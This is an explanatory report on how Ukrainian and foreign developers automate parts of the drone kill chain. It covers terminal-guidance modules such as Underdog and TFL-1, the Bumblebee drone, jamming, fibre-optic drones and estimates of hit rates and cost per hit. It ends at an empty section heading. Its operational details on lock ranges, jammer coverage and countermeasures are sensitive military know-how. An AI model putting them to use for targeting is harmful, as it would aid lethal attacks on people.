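# Ukraine as a testing ground for weapons that automate part of the kill chain

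## What a kill chain is and why Ukraine began to automate it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Since 2023, Ukrainian and foreign developers have been working with frontline units in Ukraine on weapons whose software takes over one or more of those steps. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarizes C.J. Chivers's New York Times Magazine article on this work, published at the turn of 2026. It describes government officials, arms makers, programmers and venture capitalists trying out such systems along an 800-mile front. Both Ukraine and Russia had drones increasingly able to fly, hunt and strike with little human control, and some finished the last seconds of an attack alone. These systems include Underdog, a module that steers a drone through its final approach, and the Bumblebee, an attack drone.

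Chivers reported that drones that a person flies all the way to the target remained far more numerous. Most of them are FPV drones, which are small, cheap and flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, estimates that Ukraine made close to three million of them in 2025 and Russia around two million, but *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army, gives a figure of 4.5 million a year for Ukraine. Developers have been adding software to these ordinary FPV drones.

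### One attack, step by step

Military writers often divide the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV drone team in the Donbas. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives enough detail to follow an attack through most of these steps.

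Someone first finds the target, usually through the camera of another drone. According to Molloy, 86 per cent of Ukrainian targeting data comes from small drones. A reconnaissance crew then works out where the target is and keeps watching it, which covers fixing and tracking. The next step is to decide whether to attack and with what. Higher command asks the FPV team for a sortie, and the team can decline if the weather is bad, the equipment is faulty or jammers are active. People carry out every step up to this point, working through screens.

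The team then has to launch a drone. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground. Up to a dozen teams might be sharing a handful of radio frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Once the drone is up, the pilot steers using the video in the goggles. The drone has no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator, who can usually see the reconnaissance video as well, tells the pilot where to go. One radio signal carries commands to the drone and another carries video back. If the first fails, the pilot can't control the drone, and if the second fails, the pilot can't see where it is going.

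The radio link is most likely to fail at the end of the flight. The pilot may be 10 kilometres away, and as the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the antenna. A pilot who expects this can make the drone climb, point it at the target and hope that momentum carries it there, which works tolerably against a large target but badly against a doorway. The explosion also destroys the drone's camera, so somebody has to use another camera for the last step, checking the result. When everything went well, the strike came about 15 minutes after the request.

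Jajcay kept count of how the team's sorties ended. In 43 per cent, the drone reached the right target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. Ukrainian jammers, switched on without warning, accounted for about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit but the charge failed to go off. If those categories do not overlap, roughly one sortie in ten failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries, power lines and pilots' mistakes. Jamming and interference with the radio link therefore ended about 37 per cent of sorties, nearly as many as succeeded. These are one soldier's figures from one hot sector, and commanders sometimes ordered the team to fly into jamming that it knew about. Still, they show why a developer looking for easy gains would start with the radio link.

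### How much of the chain the software does

Partial automation means that software performs one or more steps of the kill chain while people perform the rest. The most common example is target lock, in which the pilot finds and chooses a target and marks it on the screen, and software then flies the drone into it. A weapon system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each target before the system attacks it. A fully autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

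That last definition follows the US Department of Defense's. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it is broad enough to include landmines and radar-homing missiles, which are decades old. They recommend asking whether a machine performs each step in the chain, because automation matters more at some steps than at others. They worry much less about software that follows a vehicle a soldier has already identified than about software that finds the vehicle.

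Some of the Ukrainian weapons don't fit neatly into one category. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy as, in many cases, a fallback in which a person flies the drone while the link holds and software completes the attack if the link breaks. Whether that makes the drone a fully autonomous weapon depends on when the link breaks. If the pilot has already marked a target, a person has made the choice, but if the drone goes on to select a target itself, no person has.

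The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon, in law or in policy, and that Ukrainians often called a drone "autonomous" when they meant only that it had no one on board. So when a manufacturer calls its drone autonomous, one still needs to know which steps of the kill chain the software performs.

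The term "human in the loop" also needs care, because approving an attack is different from being able to stop one. CSIS reported that people still decided whether to attack, but it also described current practice as letting operators override the software. Under the American definition, a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it.

### What pushed developers towards software

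Nearly every account of why Ukraine began to automate the kill chain starts with jamming. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an officer with the call sign Secret, who commands a Ukrainian electronic warfare unit, compares the signal between drone and pilot to a song from a loudspeaker. The crude way to jam it is to drown it out with a bigger loudspeaker. A subtler way is to play a second rapper at the same speed, so that the listener cannot tell the voices apart. Spoofing goes further by feeding the drone a false message that it accepts as real. After losing the signal, some drones fly on and others return to the last place where they had it, depending on how their makers programmed them.

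Pilots on both sides responded to jamming by moving to other frequencies. In 2023, according to Molloy, FPV drones worked mainly in two radio bands. Over the next two years they spread across a much wider range, and Ukraine did not have enough jammers along the front to cover it all. Newer digital links also hop between frequencies, but hopping doesn't help when a drone loses its signal behind a hill or close to the ground. Software that can recognise the target and steer towards it deals with both problems, because it needs no signal in the last stretch of the flight. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) gives Russian electronic warfare and drones losing contact with their pilots as Ukraine's reasons for developing machine vision.

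According to CSIS, drones that navigate by themselves raise the share of successful attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80, so that one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. The study rests on interviews with officials and with companies that sell such drones, and a rough check against Jajcay's numbers suggests caution. If software had rescued all of the 37 sorties in a hundred that his team lost to radio trouble, the success rate would have risen from 43 to about 73 per cent, since about a fifth of the charges that reached a target failed to explode. That is the most his team could have achieved with such software, and it is near the bottom of the CSIS range. In practice, some of those drones lost their link before the pilot was close enough to see a target, too early for software that takes over only once the pilot has marked one. The head of one Ukrainian drone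 company, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, complained in 2024 that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch.

Physical protection is another difficulty, and the case for software is weaker here. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the Ukrainian tank commander Valentyn Bohdanov says that armoured vehicles will no longer enter an open field. He keeps his own tank hidden under webbing. The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* describes other tanks with wire cages on top. A cage can set off the charge before it touches the armour, so the attacker has to fly precisely through a gap, just when the picture tends to break up. Yet guided drones aim less precisely than a good pilot. The Ukrainian forces that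 CSIS studied expected them to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at a particular point on it. Netting can also hide targets from software. CSIS reports that recognition programs see through camouflage that deceives people, but an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that in battlefield tests the programs regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted.

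Ukraine is also short of people. Russia has many more soldiers, and officials told CSIS that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to take its people out of direct combat. Good pilots are even scarcer. FPV drones are hard to fly because they descend from racing drones, whose hobbyist pilots valued agility over ease of use. The basic Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, Jajcay wrote, and most of the pilots he met had skipped it and learned on the job. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the automated functions in between half an hour and a day. A drone developer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that one operator might eventually control strikes on several targets at once. Automation could also let pilots work from farther back, which matters because Russia has made hunting them a priority.

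After his six months, however, Jajcay advised NATO armies to buy mortars, and a better class of drone for the rare precision strike. A mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone had already hit most of his team's targets. An FPV sortie cost about $500 and a mortar shell less than $100, and a trained mortar crew could fire within five minutes. Ukraine has had less choice. Molloy notes that shortages of artillery ammunition have at times limited its firepower.

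### The cable as a rival answer

Fibre-optic drones competed with software as a way to get around jamming. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and commands and images travel through the cable instead of by radio. Jammers cannot disrupt this link, and the drone needs no free frequency. It also saves the power that a radio transmitter would use, so it can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass.

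Fibre-optic drones were attractive because they were simple, and armies had already guided missiles by wire for decades. Russia began using them in large numbers in mid-2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, while its more ambitious machine-vision projects struggled. Its Lancet attack drone could lock on to targets, but in footage from January 2024 one locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. By mid-2025 Ukraine was trying to catch up with Russia's output of fibre-optic drones.

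The fibre-optic cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling it. Several pilots told Jajcay that they actively resisted using these drones. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, who must be, if anything, more skilled. Fibre might have removed much of the reason to automate if jamming had been Ukraine's only problem, but its army is also short of pilots.

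### Combat as a development cycle

The work Chivers described runs in a loop. A unit uses a weapon in combat and sends its makers a report and footage. The makers change the software and send back a new version. Meanwhile, the enemy studies the same attacks and adapts too.

Some people do several of these jobs at once. The Dispatch describes a soldier of the Khartiia Brigade, call sign Mathematician, whose post is half research and half field testing. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, shows how quickly a system can be updated. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its software, and then it updates every listening station remotely. Molloy also measures the pace of adaptation across the drone war in weeks.

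Countermeasures can be just as quick, and they can be simple. After Secret's unit set up a new jamming system, Russian drones began flying around its position, according to route maps seen by Laichter and Moroziuk. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, the Russians repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them. They did this because a drone that matches targets against a stored picture of a clean aeroplane may fail to recognise a dirty one, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. Software may keep its advantage somewhat longer than hardware, though. According to CSIS, an opponent can copy the design of a captured drone within weeks, but encryption makes its software much harder to copy.

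### Two early readings

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that talk of an AI revolution on the battlefield was premature. Neither side had used AI-guided drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Interviews by CSIS had given an average distance of one kilometre in combat. About half a year later, Chivers's article in the Times described killer robots as already taking shape.

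The two accounts contradict each other less than their headlines do. The Institute examined how many such weapons were in use and how well they worked, and it was clearly right about the numbers. Ukraine's first large order of AI-enhanced drones, in 2024, was for 10,000, in a year when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Chivers reported on what developers had managed to build and where they were heading. The Institute's paper also contained a hint of that direction, in a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert's report of a Russian drone, then being tested in groups of two to six, that picked its targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike.

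Reporting from 2026 comes closer to Chivers's account but does not fully match it. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian article from June, Valle (2026) described people still flying the drones by hand until software took over for the last stretch, and doubted that armies would want full autonomy even if engineers could supply it. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that both sides were using more machine vision but that the automatic decision to attack was "still missing". *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that by the end of October President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that guide themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike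 a target without an operator.

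## Modules that steer the last stretch of an attack

The radio link to an FPV drone tends to fail close to the target, so developers automated that part of the flight first. They usually sell a module, which is a small computer (sometimes with its own camera) that a manufacturer adds to an ordinary drone. Its software flies the final approach. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and makers often sell it as last-mile targeting.

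### How Underdog came about

The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a module called Underdog. One of its founders, the young physicist Nazar Bigun, was leading a team of software engineers at a German start-up when Russia invaded in 2022. Bigun started a volunteer project in early 2023 that grew to build 200 FPV drones a month, Chivers reports in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Then pilots at the front began telling the volunteers that fewer drones were getting past nets, cages and jammers.

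Another founder, Dmytro Vovchuk, gives a second motive in Vector's *Automate the operation of drones. How the Ukrainian startup Norda dynamics works* (2024). The volunteers were getting far more requests for drones than they could fill, so they wanted to make each drone more effective. Soldiers said they lost most of their drones to jamming or a broken video signal. Some targets also lay beyond the radio horizon, where hills or the curve of the Earth block the signal.

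At first NORDA sold only software. Drone makers built a small computer into each drone on their own assembly lines and paid NORDA $10 to $50 per licence. The computer and licence added $50 to $100 to the cost of a drone. Vovchuk said that serial production had begun at the start of 2024 and that the company, with eight full-time staff, had sold 10,000 licences by September. He put revenue at $121,100, or about $12 per licence if that figure covered all sales to date. The New York Times reported that NORDA spent much of 2024 testing a prototype. Both accounts may be right, because late that year Vovchuk was still presenting a universal box, which would fit any drone, as a new product, and Underdog is such a box.

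The first versions of Underdog could attack only stationary targets. After repeated updates, the software could chase a moving vehicle. Its range grew from 400 metres in the early modules to 2,000 metres with the fifth version of the software, in the summer of 2025. A board at the company listed early hits, including artillery pieces, trucks, mobile radars and a tank. By the end of 2025, NORDA, which had eight employees a year earlier, had delivered more than 50,000 modules to frontline units, presumably by its own count. That was enough for at most about one in sixty of the FPV drones Ukraine made that year.

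### What happens at target lock

A pilot using an Underdog module flies the drone by hand from take-off until the target comes into view. A window on the screen then shows a stabilised close-up of the area under the cursor. This helps because the cheap analogue cameras on most FPV drones give a poor picture. To engage target lock, which NORDA calls pixel lock, the pilot uses a single switch to mark the object, approve the attack and hand control to the software.

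From then on, the software has to find the marked object again in each new camera image and keep the drone flying towards it. When The Fourth Law, a rival company, demonstrated its module to CSIS, one algorithm followed a truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved.

The simplest trackers follow a patch of pixels without identifying what it shows. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares them to the focus tracking on a digital camera. When a truck drives into the shade or under trees, the patch changes and the tracker may lose it. A tracker trained to recognize trucks is more likely to keep following it. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who describes such a system. It has a memory of cars and motorcycles, and if Mex places the marker roughly, the system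 adjusts it to the car.

Lock range matters because the pilot has to lock onto the target before the drone enters a jammed area. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. An early Underdog, which had a range of 400 metres, could therefore lock from just outside that radius and fly in. With a range of 2,000 metres, a pilot can also lock before the drone drops behind a hill. Target lock doesn't help against jammers farther forward, so some products have a separate function for those. The VGI-9, another widely used targeting system, has a kind of cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and heading until it has crossed the jammed area. Vovchuk told Vector that NORDA's software can make a jammed drone climb until the link returns.

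Onboard software also avoids the delay in the pilot's video, which CSIS reports can be two or three seconds. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a place the car has already left.

The pilot can intervene only while the radio link holds. The VGI-9 lets a pilot nudge the drone towards thinner armour, and Underdog lets the pilot take back full control. The modules are most useful after the link is lost, when no one can call the drone back, and a longer range lengthens that period. At 120 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in 12 seconds and 2,000 metres in a minute. A person has approved the target in both cases, so there is a human in the loop, but over the longer distance the approval may be a minute old when the drone arrives. In that time, an ambulance could pull up beside a targeted truck.

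### A test against a moving car

The New York Times describes a NORDA test of Underdog that Chivers watched one summer afternoon in 2025 among farm fields in western Ukraine. A company driver took a black SUV out along the tracks. The test pilot, a Polish volunteer named Janusz, sat in a van and flew an unarmed drone up to about 200 feet. Its camera showed the car less than a mile away. Janusz put the cursor on the car, selected pixel lock and took both hands off the controller. The drone went into a slow dive and within seconds had almost reached the windscreen. Then Janusz took over again and turned it aside.

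A second dive from more than 500 feet ended the same way, so close that the car's two-way radio picked up the whine of the drone's motors. The driver manoeuvred for the next half-hour, but the drone closed in each time. At one point the cursor passed over the van Janusz was sitting in, and the screen briefly showed an option to lock on to that too. Underdog left the choice of target entirely to the pilot.

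Chivers points out that the conditions were easy. It was daylight, the car was slow, and the drone never lost sight of it. There were no power lines or branches in the way, and no traffic or parked cars to confuse the software. Janusz had a working radio link throughout and broke off every dive, so the test showed that the software could follow a car, but not how often it would hit one. WhoWhatWhy describes a similar trial near Kyiv in which The Fourth Law's staff sent a drone after an old Lada covered in protective nets. That target is closer to what a pilot meets at the front, though it was still one car on a test road.

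### TFL-1 and Last Mile

Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law in Kyiv in 2023. Its module, TFL-1, does much the same job as Underdog. Velhan, citing Le Monde, writes in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres and has a special mode for armoured vehicles. Kyiv Independent put the price at about $70. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th Brigade, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) that the brigade's pilots had been flying drones with TFL-1 since March 2025. Mex, of the same brigade, told Hunder about a strike at 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank, which the crew could not have hit without such guidance.

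TAF Drones, one of Ukraine's largest makers of FPV drones, announced its own module, Last Mile, in June 2025. TAF said the module could track a stationary target from 500 metres and strike within a metre of the chosen point, Kyiv Post reported. For a target moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, the tracking distance fell to 150 metres. This is a serious limitation because a portable jammer would protect a moving truck out to 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot would have to maintain the link well inside the jammed zone before Last Mile could lock on. TAF gave no price. According to Militarnyi's *Mass Production of Last Mile Drone Homing Modules Will Be Launched*, the company promised that the module would be easy for soldiers to use and would work with day, night and thermal cameras.

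A year later TAF was building its rival's module, TFL-1, into one of its own drones, the Kolibri 10 Advance, which the two companies had certified by July 2026. According to DroneXL (2026), a pilot can lock on to a target from up to 1,000 metres away, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. If both companies' specifications are accurate, that is more than six times the range of TAF's Last Mile module against moving targets. TAF has not explained why it chose TFL-1, and public reports of how Last Mile has performed at the front are hard to find.

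The Fourth Law has grown quickly, and on 1 December 2026 it merged with Odd Systems, a camera maker that Azhnyuk also ran, because demand exceeded what the two could produce. The companies say in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) that more than 70 Ukrainian units use their autonomy systems and that "hundreds of thousands" of combat drones carry their equipment. The second figure includes cameras as well as guidance modules, so it is not a count of drones that can steer themselves. The company's communications director called its dependence on Chinese components critical.

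In autumn 2025, Azhnyuk expected most frontline drones to have this kind of guidance within six to nine months. DroneXL, citing The Defender, reported in July 2026 that Ukrainian assembly lines were producing tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules. Ukraine made about 250,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, so even 50,000 would be a fifth of that output. Other companies also sell modules, but the forecast still looks optimistic.

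### How many drones for one hit

The most quoted figures on the benefit of such software come from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that it raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS described strikes as "three to four times more likely to succeed" with the software, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated that multiple the same day.

These hit rates are roughly consistent with CSIS's statement that one or two drones now achieve what used to take eight or nine. If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. That is ten drones at 10 per cent, five at 20 per cent, 1.4 at 70 per cent and 1.25 at 80 per cent. Eight or nine drones per hit corresponds to a rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, which falls within the 10 to 20 per cent range.

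The figure of "three to four times" fits less well, because it is right only for crews that were already hitting about one time in five. A rise from 20 to 70 per cent is a 3.5-fold increase, but a rise from 10 to 80 per cent is eightfold.

How much a module improves the success rate depends heavily on how skilled the pilot already was. Elsewhere in the same report, Ukrainian operators say that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Max Makarchuk, who leads work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government body that funds and tests new military technology, used the higher range as the general rate in 2024. He thought that AI could raise it to 80 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*, which would multiply the rate by 1.6 to 2.7. Jajcay's team, at 43 per cent, also falls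 within the 30 to 50 per cent range. The larger multiples apply to beginners, or to crews under very heavy jamming.

In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy listed an FPV drone with TFL-1 installed at 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448. If the module accounts for $70 of that, the same drone without it would cost about $378. To estimate the drone cost per hit, the table divides these prices by various hit rates.

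| Drone and crew | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module, CSIS, low | 10% | 10 | $3,780 |
| No module, CSIS, high | 20% | 5 | $1,890 |
| No module, Jajcay's team | 43% | 2.3 | $879 |
| With module, first strikes by the Nemesis brigade | 50% | 2 | $896 |
| With module, CSIS, low | 70% | 1.4 | $640 |
| With module, CSIS, high | 80% | 1.25 | $560 |

On CSIS's figures, the module cuts the cost of a hit by between two-thirds and 85 per cent. In the middle rows, the Nemesis brigade, whose results with TFL-1 come from Velhan, paid about as much per hit with the module as Jajcay's team would have paid without it. The two were fighting in different places and at different times, so the comparison can't establish how well TFL-1 works, but it shows how much the saving depends on the hit rate without the module. At these prices the module adds about 19 per cent to the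 cost of a drone, so the hit rate must rise by the same proportion to cover it, for example from 43 to about 51 per cent. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Makarchuk estimated that a simple targeting system cost about $150 per drone. At that price, Jajcay's team would have needed a hit rate of 60 per cent to break even.

The calculation leaves out the crew and the reconnaissance drone. It also treats each attempt as independent, although a strong jammer beside the target may bring down ten drones in a row. Because guided drones aim imprecisely, a crew may need a second or third hit to destroy a tank. Night flying also costs more. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* puts a drone with TFL-1 and a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias, over two and a half times the Vyriy price.

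### How good the evidence is

The hit rates in the CSIS report are figures that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed were correct, not measurements. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the report, later told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

The makers' own claims vary. In Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026), the company says its module makes missions two to four times as successful for about 10 per cent more money. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone* gives a range of two to five times. Azhnyuk has also cited preliminary results from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. The 10 per cent figure looks low, since $70 is nearly a fifth of the price of the Vyriy drone without its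 module.

The two sets of results that Velhan relays from Le Monde at least include the number of launches. When a frontline unit first tried TFL-1, all ten drones hit their targets, some of them in places that radio signals could not reach. The unit ordered 30 more modules. Nemesis, which bought 100, hit targets with about half of its first 20. Both samples are small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true hit rate are wide, running from 69 to 100 per cent for ten hits out of ten and from 27 to 73 per cent for ten out of twenty. The Nemesis result may be bad luck, but it is some evidence against a hit rate of 70 to 80 per cent.

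None of these sources describes the controlled comparison that would settle the matter, in which the same crews attack similar targets under similar jamming, with the module switched on in randomly chosen drones. Comparing reported success rates can mislead because a pilot can use target lock only after the drone has survived the flight and found a target. If the rate for ordinary drones is calculated from every launch and the rate for guided drones only from those that reached target lock, the guided drones will look much better even if the software adds nothing. CSIS does not say how its interviewees calculated their rates.

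### What pilots complain about

The most common complaint concerns moving targets. Bohdan, a pilot from the 110th Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against a vehicle on uneven ground. The angle of approach explains some of this. A drone chasing a truck from behind closes in slowly and has time to correct its course. It has little time when the two approach head-on, and it must constantly adjust its aim when the truck crosses in front of it. Human pilots face the same problem, which CSIS lists among the reasons for wanting the software.

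Clutter is also a problem. Heorhii Volkov commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, which also flies the Bumblebee. He said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a puddle with a metallic gleam for a vehicle. In one operation in Kharkiv Oblast, the unit switched on AI targeting only after a first drone had hit a hidden vehicle, because the system worked best once the target was burning and easy to see.

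Wind can also spoil an attack. A soldier called Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, for *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, that terminal guidance sometimes worked adequately but a gust near the ground could push the drone off course. A human pilot who misses may pull up and try again, but the software cannot start a second pass on its own. Bison had not seen such systems in widespread use. That may partly reflect where Bison served, because Ukrainian units receive very different equipment and many soldiers have never handled a guided drone.

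Some of the distrust goes back to 2024. Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the guidance company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March of that year and that interest had collapsed by June. He blamed another company for selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Units set them up badly, he said, so the drones missed and soldiers concluded that guidance did not work. As a competitor, Sakharchuk has a reason to blame someone else's product, but his account fits the same article's description of pilots buying another plain drone when an attachment costs too much.

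These complaints mostly date from 2025, and the makers have been working on them. Azhnyuk said that year that The Fourth Law's main improvement was software that still recognises a vehicle when it drives through shade or a soldier who goes under trees. NORDA was preparing an AI version of Underdog for release in November 2026. The standard version requires the pilot to spot and mark the object. InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026) reports that the new version uses a neural network to look for nine classes of target and highlights what it finds on the pilot's screen for as long as the link holds. The pilot can switch between highlighted objects and still has to authorise the strike. The stated reach against moving targets is 2 kilometres in good weather, no farther than in the summer of 2025.

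In this version, the software starts to help find the target as well as hit it. Bigun wants to combine it with navigation that doesn't need satellites, and plans to fly what he calls fully autonomous strike missions from early 2027. If a drone on such a mission chooses a target from one of the nine classes by itself, no pilot will have approved that target.

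## The Bumblebee's combat trials

The Bumblebee is a complete drone, unlike Underdog and TFL-1, which are add-ons for other companies' drones. Its makers designed the small grey quadcopter together with the software that flies it. It comes from a venture of Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. Several Ukrainian brigades began testing it in combat in the winter of 2024–25.

Chivers's article in The New York Times opens with a Bumblebee strike one morning in 2025. A surveillance drone had found signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. One Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. A pilot with the call sign Lipa and his navigator, Bober, of the Khartia Brigade, were assigned the third attempt.

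The Bumblebee flew high above the village, with one of its two cameras focused on the eastern side of a building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed they had the right place. Lipa flicked a switch to hand control to the software, which adjusted the drone's heading and speed to reach the building. The drone lost its connection with the crew on the way down but kept going, hit an outside wall and exploded. Another drone filmed the strike.

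People had found the position, decided to attack it, picked out the building and approved the strike. The software flew the last stretch, and once the connection was lost, Lipa could not have called the drone off. People also had to check the result, which they could do only partly because the video did not show whether the blast had hurt anyone inside. Lipa assumed that the Russians would now move. Two failures and one success against a stationary target are weak evidence for comparing the drones, since the jamming may have varied between attempts.

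### Schmidt's venture and the brigades it chose

Schmidt chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and led a national commission on artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2021. After visiting front-line units, Schmidt and Roper (2023) wrote in Time that modern warfare "now transforms at startup speeds". Will Roper, a former Pentagon innovation chief, also worked with White Stork, the company Schmidt founded that year. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*, Schmidt set out to build attack drones, but Ukrainian officials wanted help against Shaheds more urgently. The venture ended up making both attack drones and an interceptor called Merops.

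White Stork worked in secret and renamed itself Project Eagle shortly after Forbes reported on it. UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, which reposts the Forbes reporting, lists several associated companies, including Swift Beat. Schmidt declined to answer Chivers's questions, so the evidence of his motives comes from his public appearances. At Stanford in 2024, he described himself as a "licensed arms dealer" and said he had gone into drones after seeing Russian tanks destroy apartments with old women and children inside. He argued that drones could do away with tanks, artillery and mortars and make it practically impossible to invade a country by land.

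Chivers compares this with Richard Gatling's hope, in 1877, that his rapid-firing gun would make large armies unnecessary. Schmidt's version of that hope depends on drones helping defenders more than attackers. Drones have helped Ukraine blunt the assaults of a much larger army, but Russia has kept attacking, with drones of its own. There is also a commercial motive, or at least a benefit, because a weapon with a combat record is easier to sell.

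The venture seems to have picked its partners carefully. The Khartia Brigade, formed in 2022 to defend Kharkiv and now part of the National Guard, already keeps statistics on its own fighting, so it can tell a developer a good deal about a new drone. Its officers use software to find patterns in data from ground cameras, sensors and reconnaissance drones, such as the hours when Russian troops resupply a position, and they time their drone strikes to match. The brigade is also far better organised than most, so an average unit would probably have got less out of the same weapon.

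### From a cellar entrance to a moving armoured vehicle

By autumn 2024, Schmidt's operation had hired former Ukrainian soldiers, who met active drone teams near Kyiv and trained them on the new weapons. In December, a test pilot flew the Bumblebee near Kupiansk, east of Kharkiv. He told The New York Times that his team then gave it progressively harder tasks against Russian positions and vehicles. One of the first strikes hit the entrance to a root cellar where Russian soldiers were sheltering.

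The same pilot said that in January 2025 a Bumblebee attacking on its own stopped a supply truck driving behind Russian lines. In April, after more updates, the team attacked a moving armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and heavy anti-drone protection. The first Bumblebee hit the vehicle but didn't stop it, and a second immobilised it. Jamming, movement and physical protection had all been defeating FPV pilots. The software handled the first two, but the armour and cages required a second drone.

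In a sales pamphlet that circulated in Ukraine, the maker said the Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring. Pilots said later in the year that they had flown thousands more. By then Khartia had begun to use Bumblebees in sequence with other drones. Serhii, a Bumblebee pilot and the brigade's chief technical consultant, described an attack on a howitzer in a log-roofed bunker inside Russia. One Bumblebee set fire to the camouflage netting, and the next broke through the roof. An ordinary FPV drone flew in through the hole, and a third Bumblebee then scattered ten small anti-personnel mines around the site. The strikes came no more than two minutes apart. The broad American definition of an autonomous weapon includes landmines, and under that definition the mines were the most autonomous part of the attack.

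Crews can also fly the drone over the internet, as Lipa did at Borysivka. When Schmidt visited Kyiv in the summer of 2025, he watched a Khartia team fly a Bumblebee that a ground crew had released outside Kharkiv. It crossed the lines and hit a Russian military van about 300 miles from the pilots, according to footage and people familiar with the mission. Flying over the internet takes pilots out of the area where Russian crews hunt them, but the drone still needs a ground station within range, and jammers can still attack the link between the two.

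### How the drone improved between flights

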